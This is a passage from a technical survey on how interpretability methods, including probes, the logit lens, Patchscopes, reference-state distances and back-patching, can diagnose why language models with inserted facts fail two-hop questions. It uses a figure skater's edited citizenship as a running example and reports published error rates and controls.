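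Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether any linear probe can separate inserted falsehoods from truths. They inserted 20 false and 20 true facts into Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 facts they had not inserted. They trained probes at layer 15 on 59 of these 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the inserted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones that came from generated documents. These were all the invented events from after the model's training data ends and three of the five from before. A skater's change of citizenship would belong with the events from before.

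A probe can distinguish an inserted fact from a genuine one even if the model doesn't treat the inserted fact as false. When researchers broke one such probe down into interpretable features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how ordinary a text sounds. The generated documents contain more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have relied on that difference.

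The researcher runs a truth probe on a sentence that names both the skater and Latvia. The probe can show that the model represents the inserted fact much like other facts, which is evidence about storage. Because that sentence already names Latvia, the researcher needs the country probe to test whether the model also represents Latvia when it processes a question that names no country.

### The logit lens and related methods

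The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

P(word | h) = softmax(U · norm(h))

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and U is the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for each token. The researcher plots the rank of "Latvia", "Russia" and "Portugal" layer by layer. The method is cheap and works for any relation, but it assumes that middle layers represent an entity in the same way as the last layer represents the next word.

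*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) describes two related methods that relax that assumption. One trains a linear correction for each layer, so that h becomes Ah + b before it reaches the output layer. The other, the Jacobian lens, multiplies h by the average derivative of later states with respect to h, which estimates how a change in h would affect what the model goes on to write. Rohweder and colleagues add a version for entities that averages the derivative over entities of one type in the neutral prompt "{} is known for", to see what the model is ready to output about a particular person or country.

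All these lenses return tokens, and usually only the first token of a name can be checked. For universities this is often just "University", which was the model's answer for 54 of the 91 people in one of Rohweder and colleagues' relations. The skater's question has a similar problem, because "Latvia" and "Latvian" may begin with the same token, depending on the model. Asking for the capital instead avoids this, since "Riga" does not resemble the country's name.

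### Finding the update that adds the entity

The hidden state at the last token is a running sum, so a researcher can also apply the logit lens to one update at a time. This is the extraction test of Geva and colleagues. For the attention output a at a given layer, it checks whether the attribute is the top-ranked word:

argmax(U · norm(a)) = attribute?

An update that promotes "Latvia" shows the layer at which attention adds it. For the skater, the test is worth running at both "citizenship" and "is", because attention at "citizenship" can use information from her name.

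The test often finds nothing in two-hop questions, even when the model answers correctly, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one. Biran and colleagues ran it at the last token, looking for the first token of the model's output. Among correctly answered questions, that token ranked first in at least one attention update in 10% to 29% of cases, depending on the model, and in at least one MLP update in 18% to 69%.

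Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, applied both kinds of reading to edited models that revert to the old fact. They began ordinary prompts with misleading text, which was a Wikipedia summary of the old object, the old object's name repeated, or a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" After an AlphaEdit edit, Llama-3-8B returned the new object on every plain prompt, but the old one on 73% of the prompts that began with the Wikipedia summary. The test set contained only cases that had already reverted after one of three other editing methods, so 73% is not a typical rate.

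At the end of the subject's name, the logit lens ranked the new object above the old one throughout the early layers, even after the misleading text. The text did lower the new object's probability there. The old object returned at the last token, in the later layers, and it came from attention updates and not from MLP updates. To find the attention heads responsible, Xie and colleagues applied the lens to the output of each head:

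P(old object | W_O x)

where x is the head's input to the output matrix and W_O is the head's part of that matrix. They then switched off every head that gave the old object a probability above 0.1. Across three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the old object's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points, while the new object's rose by only 3 to 14. The heads are part of the cause, but the new fact does not simply take over once they are gone.

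These prompts have one hop, but a two-hop question could fail in the same way. Latvia could be readable from the activations at the skater's name, while unedited attention heads bring Russia back later. A researcher who looked only for Latvia would miss the reason for the wrong answer.

### Decoding a relation

The logit lens asks which word a hidden state favours. Linear relation decoding asks what the state gives for one particular relation, such as the official language. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate everything the model does between the subject and the answer by a single linear map. Let s be the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and F(s) the final state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the object. Near an example sᵢ,

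F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of F at sᵢ. Averaging over eight examples of the relation gives

W = mean(Jᵢ), b = mean(F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ), decoded object = top word of U · norm(βWs + b)

The constant β is larger than 1 because the averaged derivative underestimates how strongly the output responds to the subject. Hernandez and colleagues judge a map by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which it gives the same first token as the full model. On GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of 47 relations. Applying the logit lens directly to the subject's state did worse. They call the map an attribute lens when it is applied to the state at every layer. This shows where the object of a given relation is available in the model, even if the model never outputs it.

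The method works well only for some relations. On OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues measured 87.5% faithfulness for the capital of a country and 7.5% for the father of a person. They chose the layer and β using the same subjects they scored, so even these figures may be somewhat high. Across 28 relations, faithfulness correlated at 0.74 with how prominent the answer already was in the subject's representation, which they measured without using the relation. A model may therefore have a fact even when decoding fails, because the attribute may not be prominent in the subject's state.

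The method allows two tests for the skater. Applying a map for citizenship at the end of her name shows whether her representation now yields Latvia. Applying a map for a country's official language or capital at "citizenship" shows which country's attributes the bridge position can supply. The second test is closer to what the second hop requires, but it assumes that a map fitted on named countries also works on a country that the prompt only describes. The researcher should check this assumption in the unedited model.

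### Patchscopes

Patchscopes lets the model put a hidden state into words. Biran and colleagues first ran a two-hop question and saved the state at the bridge position after some layer ℓ. They then ran a second prompt, which lists three names with short descriptions, starting with "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends in the placeholder "x". During this run they overwrote the placeholder's state at some layer m:

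state of "x" at layer m ← state at the bridge position after layer ℓ

The model continues the list with a name and a description. If it writes about John Lennon, the saved state probably encoded him, because the second prompt contains nothing else that points to him.

Patching the state into a second prompt works for names of any length and needs no training. Biran and colleagues also prefer it to probes because the model itself extracts the entity, which makes it more plausible that the model could extract it while answering the question. It doesn't prove this, however, because the second prompt is built to draw out a name, and a state from layer 15 that enters the second prompt at layer 3 passes through twelve extra layers of processing. Dai and colleagues' self-patching method instead puts the state back into the question and scores the answer.

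Biran and colleagues provide the main evidence on where bridge entities appear for facts learned in pre-training. After removing likely shortcuts from their 82,020 questions, they drew two sets for each of six models. The correct set contains questions where the model got both the two-hop question and its first hop right. The failed set contains those where the model answered each hop correctly by itself but got the two-hop question wrong. They took at most 100 correct and 50 failed questions for each type of bridge entity, such as people or countries, which left 172 to 656 correct and 202 to 595 failed questions per model.

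They generated three texts for every pair of layers ℓ and m, which makes 3,072 texts per question and position for a model with 32 layers. They counted the entity as decoded if at least one of these texts was about it. Each cell in the table gives the share of questions where the entity was decoded and, in brackets, the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Questions | Bridge, at bridge position | Bridge, at last token | Answer, at last token |
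|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | Correct | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
| | Failed | 41% (9.1) | 36% (16.4) | 47% (17.5) |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | Correct | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| | Failed | 48% (7.4) | 37% (17.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | Correct | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
| | Failed | 46% (11.9) | 25% (15.3) | 40% (17.2) |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | Correct | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
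| | Failed | 57% (29.2) | 46% (34.5) | 50% (35.9) |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | Correct | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| | Failed | 78% (4.9) | 67% (9.2) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | Correct | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |
| | Failed | 61% (6.3) | 42% (12.9) | 52% (17.2) |

Patchscopes can read the bridge entity almost as often in failed questions (41% to 78%) as in correct ones (46% to 75%). So when these models rely on their own knowledge, they often fail to use a bridge entity that is present (a use failure). In a third to two thirds of the failed questions, the correct answer was also readable at the last token, but the model gave a different one. Patchscopes also finds no bridge entity in many correct questions, so either it misses many bridges or the models answered those questions without one.

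Biran and colleagues conclude that models generally resolve the bridge entity later on questions they fail. This pattern holds in four of the six models, most clearly in Llama 3 8B, where the average rises from layer 8.9 to 11.9. In Llama 2 7B the difference is only 0.2 layers, and in two models the bridge appears slightly earlier in failed questions. The averages alone are fairly weak evidence that lateness causes the failures, and the researchers tested this idea separately by back-patching, which moves late states to earlier layers.

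They also looked for the layer at which information passes from the bridge position to the last token, using Patchscopes, the projection of individual updates, and a test that blocks attention between the two positions. At least one of the three methods detected the transfer in 71% to 97% of questions, depending on the model and the set. In Llama 3 8B, the transfer first appeared around layer 10 in questions answered correctly, soon after the bridge had formed. In failed questions it appeared around layer 7, well before the average layer at which the bridge appeared, so the model seems to pass on an unfinished result. The two results aren't quite comparable, though, because blocking had to destroy the right answer to count as a detection in the correct set, while any change to the generated text counted in the failed set.

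The last-token readings deserve less weight than those at the bridge position. In three of the six models, the answer first appeared at the last token before the bridge entity did, on average, even on questions the model got right. When the entity appears after the answer, the model is unlikely to have used it to produce that answer.

Longer questions are harder to interpret. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same Patchscopes set-up on MQuAKE questions that unedited GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They found the expected order for two-hop questions. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at the end of the subject's name around layer 5, and the answer appeared at the last token around layer 10. With four hops, the final answer was readable at the last token by about layer 4, before the first bridge entity appeared at the subject. They suggest that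 the early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. They also warn that the texts generated from early layers can be noisy, and report filtered results alongside the raw ones. The layer order is still usable for diagnosing two-hop questions, but it is little help in identifying which hop failed on longer chains.

Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues found bridge entities in early layers that were not among the logit lens's top words. This complicates Shi's result for the unedited Qwen2.5-7B. On 1,302 facts about who wrote a book or other work, the author was among the logit lens's top ten tokens in 78% of cases at the end of "… was written by". At the bridge position of "The person who wrote … died in", the figure was at most 0.1% at any layer from 8 to 26. Shi concludes that the model stores even its own facts as answers to output.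 But the lens may instead be unable to read an entity at that position, in which case its failure to show Latvia after an edit would be only weak evidence that the entity is absent.

### Distance to a reference state

The last method compares the bridge position with an example of what the entity normally looks like inside the model. Shi runs the unedited model on the neutral sentence "This is about Latvia" and saves the hidden state at the last token of "Latvia" after each layer. Call this reference state e(Latvia). The distance of the state h at the bridge position, in the same layer, is

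d(Latvia) = ‖h − e(Latvia)‖² / ‖e(Latvia)‖²

A distance of 0 means the states are identical, and an all-zero state would have a distance of 1. The researcher computes the same distance for Russia and an unrelated country, then checks which distance is smallest in each layer, up to the layer where later tokens stop using information from the bridge position.

The method needs access to the unedited model but no training or labelled data. It handles names that span several tokens, and it compares the bridge with the state that the second hop would normally use. The wording of the neutral sentence seems to matter little, since three different sentences led to similar accuracy when Shi used reference states as training targets.

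This method is limited because a hidden state contains much more than an entity. The words "holds citizenship" also affect it, so its distance to Latvia will not be 0 even if the model has retrieved Latvia perfectly. The distance is meaningful only when compared with the distances to other entities and with those in the unedited model. In Shi's questions, the hidden state at the bridge position in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of cases before the edit, when the model could not yet have stored the new fact, and in 38% after plain fine-tuning.

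### What the skater's question should show

The table lists what each method should show for Lipnitskaya if the model has a storage failure or a retrieval failure. It assumes that each method found Russia on the unedited model.

| Method | Retrieval failure | Use failure |
|---|---|---|
| Country probe at "citizenship" | Russia, or no clear country | Latvia |
| Logit lens at "citizenship" | "Russia" above "Latvia", or both ranked low | "Latvia" above "Russia" in some layers |
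| Attention updates at "citizenship" | None promotes "Latvia" | At least one promotes "Latvia" |
| Decoding the official language at "citizenship" | "Russian", or no language | "Latvian", although the model answers something else |
| Patchscopes at "citizenship" | A text about Russia, or about no particular country | A text about Latvia |
| Distance to reference states | Closer to Russia, or to neither country | Closer to Latvia in some layers |

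The readings at "is" depend on which wrong answer the model gives. After plain fine-tuning it writes "Latvia", so the upper layers at "is" will favour "Latvia" under either failure, and only readings at the bridge position can distinguish the two. After CaKE it writes "Russian". Finding "Latvia" at "is" would then be evidence of a use failure, because the model is not about to output it.

Latvia may also appear at "citizenship" only from layer 24 onward, which in Qwen2.5-7B is too late to affect most answers. This counts as a use failure, even though the second hop may have used Russia, as in a retrieval failure. The layer at which Latvia first overtakes Russia is therefore worth recording along with the yes-or-no result.

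## How often such readings mislead

A method that reads entities from hidden states can miss an entity that the model represents, or report one that the model doesn't represent. If the method misses Latvia, the entity from an inserted fact, at "citizenship", a use failure looks like a retrieval failure, and the reverse happens if it reports Latvia when the model hasn't retrieved it. Both errors are common enough that one reading of one question is weak evidence for either diagnosis.

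### Entities that the methods miss

Measuring how often a reading misses an entity requires hidden states that certainly contain it. Those at the last token of a correctly answered question qualify, because the model outputs the answer from there. In the six models that Biran and colleagues tested, Patchscopes failed to find the answer at that token in 14% to 29% of correctly answered questions.

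At the bridge position, the rate was only 46% to 75%. Many of the remaining questions are presumably misses too, and Biran and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The miss rate probably also depends on the type of entity. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) applied Patchscopes to Mistral 7B and found the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year. Years may be harder to decode from a hidden state, but the model was also better at combining facts through countries, so it may have formed those bridges more often.

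The logit lens did far worse in Shi's test on facts about authors, where it found the author at the bridge position in at most 0.1% of cases. Yet Qwen2.5-7B answered 27% of 758 two-hop questions of this kind. Unless the model reached nearly all of those answers without using the author, the lens missed an entity that the model was using.

Shi also checked whether the bridge position encodes the author in a different format, by fitting a linear map from bridge states to the model's states when it reads the author's name. On authors left out of the fitting, the mapped states gave an accuracy of 0.23 to 0.27, no better than leaving the bridge states unchanged. That favours Shi's view that the entity isn't there in usable form. But the map was fitted on half of the authors, a few hundred examples at most, which may be too few for vectors of several thousand numbers.

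Decoders trained to read hidden states can also miss information in them. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what a state represents from what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

### What a positive reading is worth

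A likelihood ratio expresses how far a test result should change a researcher's mind. For a reading that finds the bridge entity, Biran and colleagues' data give

LR = P(entity found | model answers correctly) / P(entity found | model fails)

The odds of a correct answer after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (LR). A ratio of 10 would raise an even chance to 91%, and a ratio of 1 would leave it unchanged. For Llama 2 7B, the ratio when Patchscopes finds the entity is 0.56 / 0.41, or about 1.4, which raises an even chance to 58%. When Patchscopes does not find the entity, the ratio is 0.44 / 0.59, and an even chance falls to 43%. For Llama 3 8B, both rates are 46%, so the reading does not help predict whether the model will answer correctly.

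| Model | Bridge found at bridge position | Bridge not found at bridge position | Bridge found at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.37 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Pythia 12B | 1.20 | 0.69 | 1.57 |

Sampling error matters at this sample size. With 388 correct and 351 failed questions, the 95% interval for Llama 2 7B runs from about 1.2 to 1.6. In Pythia 6.9B, finding the entity is associated with a very slightly lower chance of a correct answer, which is probably noise.

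These ratios compare questions the models answered correctly with questions they got wrong. The models could answer the first hop of every question in both sets, so John Lennon may have been equally present in both. A perfect detector would give a ratio of 1 if the models always retrieved the bridge and failed only afterwards, which would mean that use failures are very common. A detector that picked up a general association between "Imagine" and Lennon, whatever the question, would also give a ratio of 1, but its readings would be irrelevant. Decoding rates alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

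Before an edit, the model cannot have retrieved the new fact, such as Latvia as Lipnitskaya's country, so the 23% of questions in which Shi's distance test favoured the new entity at that stage are all false alarms. In the other 77%, the state was closer to the old entity, which was then correct, so 77% is a rough estimate of how often the test detects an entity the model does know. The ratio for presence is then 0.77 / 0.23, or 3.3, which is useful but far from conclusive.

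The same two numbers correct the result after fine-tuning, when 38% of the states were closer to the new entity. If a share p of the bridge states really represents the new entity, then

0.38 = 0.77p + 0.23(1 − p), which gives p = 0.15 / 0.54 ≈ 0.28

On this estimate, fine-tuning put the new entity at the bridge in a little over a quarter of the questions, and more than 40% of the positive readings were false alarms. The calculation assumes that fine-tuning changed neither error rate. With at most 213 questions, sampling error alone could put the first figure between roughly 10% and 45%.

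Shi's distances predict answers better than Biran and colleagues' Patchscopes readings. After plain fine-tuning, CaKE, or a third training method, the models correctly answered 36% to 45% of the questions whose bridge was closer to the new entity in most of the relevant layers, and 14% to 24% of the rest. The models were therefore roughly twice as likely to answer correctly when the reading was positive, but even then they got more than half of the questions wrong.

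### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can score well without showing much about the model, because the probe is itself a trained classifier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with language, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

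selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe did about as well on the real tags (97.2%) but reached only 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. This is a good reason to use a linear probe for the skater's country. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. A researcher looking for the layer where Latvia appears could likewise be misled by comparing accuracy alone.

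The country probe needs a control other than random labels, because the researcher tests it on people it hasn't seen, and no probe could guess a random country for a new person. The probe might still predict a new person's country from the look of their name. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts its label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that relies on position alone does equally well on the real and shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels. For the skater, the researcher could shuffle citizenships among people with similar-looking names. If the probe does no better on the true countries than on the shuffled ones, it is probably relying on the name. For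 Lipnitskaya, whose name suggests Russia, such a probe would cause a miss rather than a false alarm.

Later work questions what a control score measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracted parts of speech by prompting a model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison. The paper's other tests suggested the opposite, so it rejects the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A model's representations may make some arbitrary assignments easier to learn than others. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it does not prove that the model lacks the information.

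Another control runs the analysis on a network with random weights, which cannot have learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe trained on a randomly initialised BERT, another early language model, classified the sentiment of film reviews with better-than-trivial accuracy. Comparing real networks with random ones removed some findings from standard probing analyses and made others much smaller. For an inserted fact, the unedited model is a stricter comparison, because it differs from the edited model only by the edit.

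### Decoders that already know the fact

Patchscopes can mislead in a different way, because the model that puts the hidden state into words is usually the edited model itself, which has been trained to link Lipnitskaya with Latvia. If the state at "citizenship" contains only the information that the phrase is about Lipnitskaya's citizenship, the model could supply "Latvia" from its weights while decoding, even though it had not retrieved it when processing the question.

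Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that such readings can mislead. They tested Patchscopes and LIT, a method that trains the decoder to answer questions about hidden states. On six kinds of facts used as a test in earlier studies, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 38% with Patchscopes and 64% with LIT, but it also averaged 64% when given only the original text and no hidden states. These tests therefore could not show that the decoder was reading anything beyond the input.

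Li and colleagues then made up people with invented countries, foods, sports and other attributes, and fine-tuned one copy of the model on these facts. The most informative comparison is between two experiments in which the decoder had learned the facts. When the model under examination had learned them too, Patchscopes recovered 18% to 47% of them, depending on the attribute. When that model had not been trained on them, a faithful decoder should have recovered none, but Patchscopes still output 24% to 50% of them, so whether the examined model had learned the facts made no visible difference.

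Guessing accounts for some of this. Each attribute had at most ten possible values. Patchscopes produced one output for each layer that received the state, and was marked correct if any of them contained the right value. LIT produced only one output, and still scored 12% to 45% on the model that lacked the facts.

Natural language autoencoders are a newer kind of decoder in which one model describes a hidden state in free text and a second tries to rebuild the state from that description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four released versions, for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another language model judged 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions to be unsupported or contradicted by the source text. One description got a singer's real name wrong and gave several incompatible versions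 of it, which is a serious fault in a method for identifying entities. The descriptions still carried enough information for a reader model to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

However, the figures of 76% to 93% overstate the problem for bridge entities. The judge compared each claim with the text, so it could count a correctly reported country as unsupported if the text never named it.

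Repeating the decoding helps only with random errors. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines whether agreement among an oracle's repeated answers can serve as a probability that the answer is right. A decoder that itself stores Lipnitskaya's new citizenship may answer "Latvia" every time, so agreement cannot show that the answer came from the hidden state.

### Noise and the order of appearance

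Liu and colleagues point out that the noisy text Patchscopes generates from early layers can mention common entities such as countries and cities. Some of these will match the bridge entity by accident.

The usual scoring rule makes such accidents more likely, because it requires only one match among 3,072 texts. If each text independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the entity by accident, the rule would give a false positive in 26% of questions. At 1 in 1,000, the figure would be 95%. The real rates should be lower, because texts from neighbouring layers resemble each other. Even so, a high detection rate means little until the researcher has measured how often the same rule detects an unrelated entity.

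Noise has an even larger effect on the layer at which an entity first appears, since a single accidental match in layer 2 can set it. This matters because researchers use the order in which entities appear to infer how a model reached its answer. If the bridge appears before the answer, the model presumably worked through the two hops in turn. Liu and colleagues found that this order does not always hold on longer questions, and the table gives the average layers of first appearance behind that finding. The models answered all of these questions and their single hops correctly.

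| Model | Hops | Questions | First bridge, at subject | First bridge, at last token | Answer, at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.6 | 11.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.6 | 19.4 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where the answer appears before the first bridge, as in the last row. GPT-J shows a weaker version on four-hop questions, where the answer comes first only if both it and the bridge are read from the last token.

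The averages hide many reversals on two-hop questions too. Among 258 two-hop questions in which Patchscopes found both entities in Llama 3 8B, the answer appeared strictly before the bridge in 37%. The figure was 46% with three hops and 70% with four. The expected order on two-hop questions therefore holds only on average, and it cannot support a diagnosis of a single question such as Lipnitskaya's.

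Some of the inversion may be noise. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of generated texts least similar to the original question. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer's lead over the first bridge shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. Discarding the least similar 90% for each question separately left a lead of 0.8 layers. The answer still led under both filters, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the filtering method.

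Liu and colleagues argue that the early answer is a kind of intuition that can influence the model's choice. When they corrupted hidden states at different tokens in GPT-J, early-layer states at the last few tokens mattered more than those at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, the states at the last few tokens mattered much less, although this model shows the clearest inversion. So an answer can be readable early without having much effect on the output.

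Timing is therefore weak evidence in the skater example. If "Latvian" becomes readable at "is" before "Latvia" does at "citizenship", the model may have taken a shortcut, the reading at "citizenship" may have missed "Latvia" in the earlier layers, or "Latvian" may have appeared in an early text by accident. Similarly, a late first appearance of "Latvia" does not show that the model retrieved it too late.

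### Readable but unused

Even a correct reading shows only that a hidden state contains information about Latvia. Later layers use only some directions of that state, so a probe or Patchscopes can recover information that has no effect on the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B down into interpretable features, then ranked the features separately by how closely they matched the probe and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Switching off the same number of features that ranked high only for matching the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%.

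A model's internal states can also affect its prediction when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, replacing tokens' states in the middle layers changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from certain tokens, but replacing those tokens' states no longer affected the prediction.

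Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of an entity that is present but unused in two-hop questions, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts and on two-hop questions built from some of those facts. The model learned every fact, but it learned to answer new two-hop questions only if the second fact had already been part of a two-hop question in training. On the others it stayed near chance.

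The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly by layer 5, but the upper layers had never learned to look up the second fact from an entity formed inside the model. When a single-hop question names the entity, the lower layers can find the answer by themselves, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the single facts, using hidden states instead of words as input, accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially.

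A perfect reading of this model's bridge entity would have been positive on questions that the model almost always got wrong. The skater example is less extreme, because the fact that people in Latvia speak Latvian probably appears in many different contexts in a pre-trained model's training data.

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses the information a decoder finds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a removal test by Elazar and colleagues. The researcher uses a linear probe to find the direction that carries a piece of information, deletes that direction from the hidden states, and measures how much the model's performance falls. Patching goes further and replaces the original state with a different one.

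### Controls to run with every reading

The controls below only require more runs of the same method. They work best on a set of a hundred or more edits, because they estimate error rates and cannot show whether a single result is correct.

The comparison with the old entity matters because a hidden state can contain traces of both countries. If Russia is just as readable as Latvia, the result is compatible with a retrieval failure.

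The unrelated entity shows how often a name appears by chance. Random output favours common names, so this entity should be about as common in ordinary text as the new one. Estonia is a closer match for Latvia than Portugal is, but it may share real associations with Latvia, so using several countries is safer. If Patchscopes finds the unrelated countries in 20% of questions, finding Latvia in 25% is weak evidence that the model's hidden states encode Latvia.

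Running the method on the unedited model with the same settings measures its false positive rate (how often it reports the new entity before anyone has inserted it) and its false negative rate (how often it misses the old one).

Finally, Patchscopes and similar methods need a decoder without the edit. The researcher runs the two-hop question on the edited model, saves the hidden state, and inserts it into the second prompt in the unedited model. With a LoRA edit, the researcher only has to switch off the extra weights for the second run. The unedited decoder lacks the inserted link between Lipnitskaya and Latvia, so if it produces text about Latvia more often than about the unrelated countries, the information most likely came from the saved state.

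The opposite result is much harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people with real but randomly assigned attributes, decoders that had not learned these facts recovered hardly any of them. They more often produced attributes typical of people with such names. An unedited decoder given a state about Yulia Lipnitskaya may likewise write "Russia" from its own training, regardless of what the edited model had retrieved.

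## Moving the model's own activations between layers

The least invasive way to intervene on a model's hidden states adds no outside information. The researcher saves a state while the model processes the two-hop question, writes it back into the same question at a different layer, and lets the model finish. If the edited model now answers "Latvian" instead of "Latvia", that answer came entirely from the question and the model's own weights. Unless the new answer is correct by chance, the insertion stored the fact, and the model failed because of where or when it processed that fact.

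### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues proposed back-patching to test their explanation that the bridge entity often emerges too late. It works as follows:

1. Run "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and save the hidden state at one token after a late layer, say layer 20.
2. Run the same prompt again, and after an earlier layer, say layer 8, overwrite the state at the same token with the saved one.
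3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and generate text, always taking the most probable token.
4. Repeat this for every combination of a source layer and an earlier target layer.

In this example, the saved state goes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. If it represents John Lennon, layers that normally run before this representation forms can now add what they store about him.

The test questions were the failed ones from the Patchscopes experiments, all about facts from pre-training. A question counted as rescued if at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer.

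| Model | Layers | Pairs of layers | Rescued at the bridge position | Rescued at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 630 | 63% | 62% |

The layers between which moving a state worked fit the explanation reasonably well. In Llama 2 13B, rescues at the bridge position mostly took a state from the lower layers, where the model normally resolves the first hop, and moving a state into a high layer never worked. Rescues at the last token mostly took a state from the upper layers, where the answer normally forms, and put it into lower ones. All four Llama models had more rescues at the last token than at the bridge position, which Biran and colleagues take as a hint that failures are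 more common at the last token. But the difference is below four percentage points in three of the four, and the Pythia models show the reverse.

For 100% of the questions the model had already answered correctly, at least one pair of layers also kept the answer correct under back-patching. The 100% figure doesn't measure how many pairs made the answer wrong. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which. They recommend step-by-step reasoning for better answers.

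### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues applied the same idea to inserted facts. Their method, self-patching, moves states to later layers as well as earlier ones, and it moves the states at all tokens of the subject's name ("Lipnitskaya" in the skater's question) instead of one state at the bridge position or the last token. For each source layer s and each target layer t, the researcher takes three steps:

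1. Run the two-hop question and save the states at the tokens of the subject's name after layer s.
2. Run the question again and overwrite the states at those tokens after layer t with the saved ones.
3. Finish the run and score the answer.

The result is a square map with one cell for every pair of layers, so 784 cells for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. On the diagonal, where s and t are equal, the patch replaces a state with itself, so these cells show the unpatched model's answer. A rescue occurs when the diagonal cells are wrong but at least one off-diagonal cell is correct.

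The facts came from STaRK, a knowledge base with a biomedical and an academic part. A model learned, for instance, that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It then had to name the drug that targets genes or proteins the embryo expresses. Both hops were new to the model, whereas in the skater example it had already learned in pre-training which language people speak in Latvia. Six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters each learned 1,000 facts at once through a LoRA, in 50 passes over the data. Before training, they had answered only 4% to 6% of the single-fact questions.

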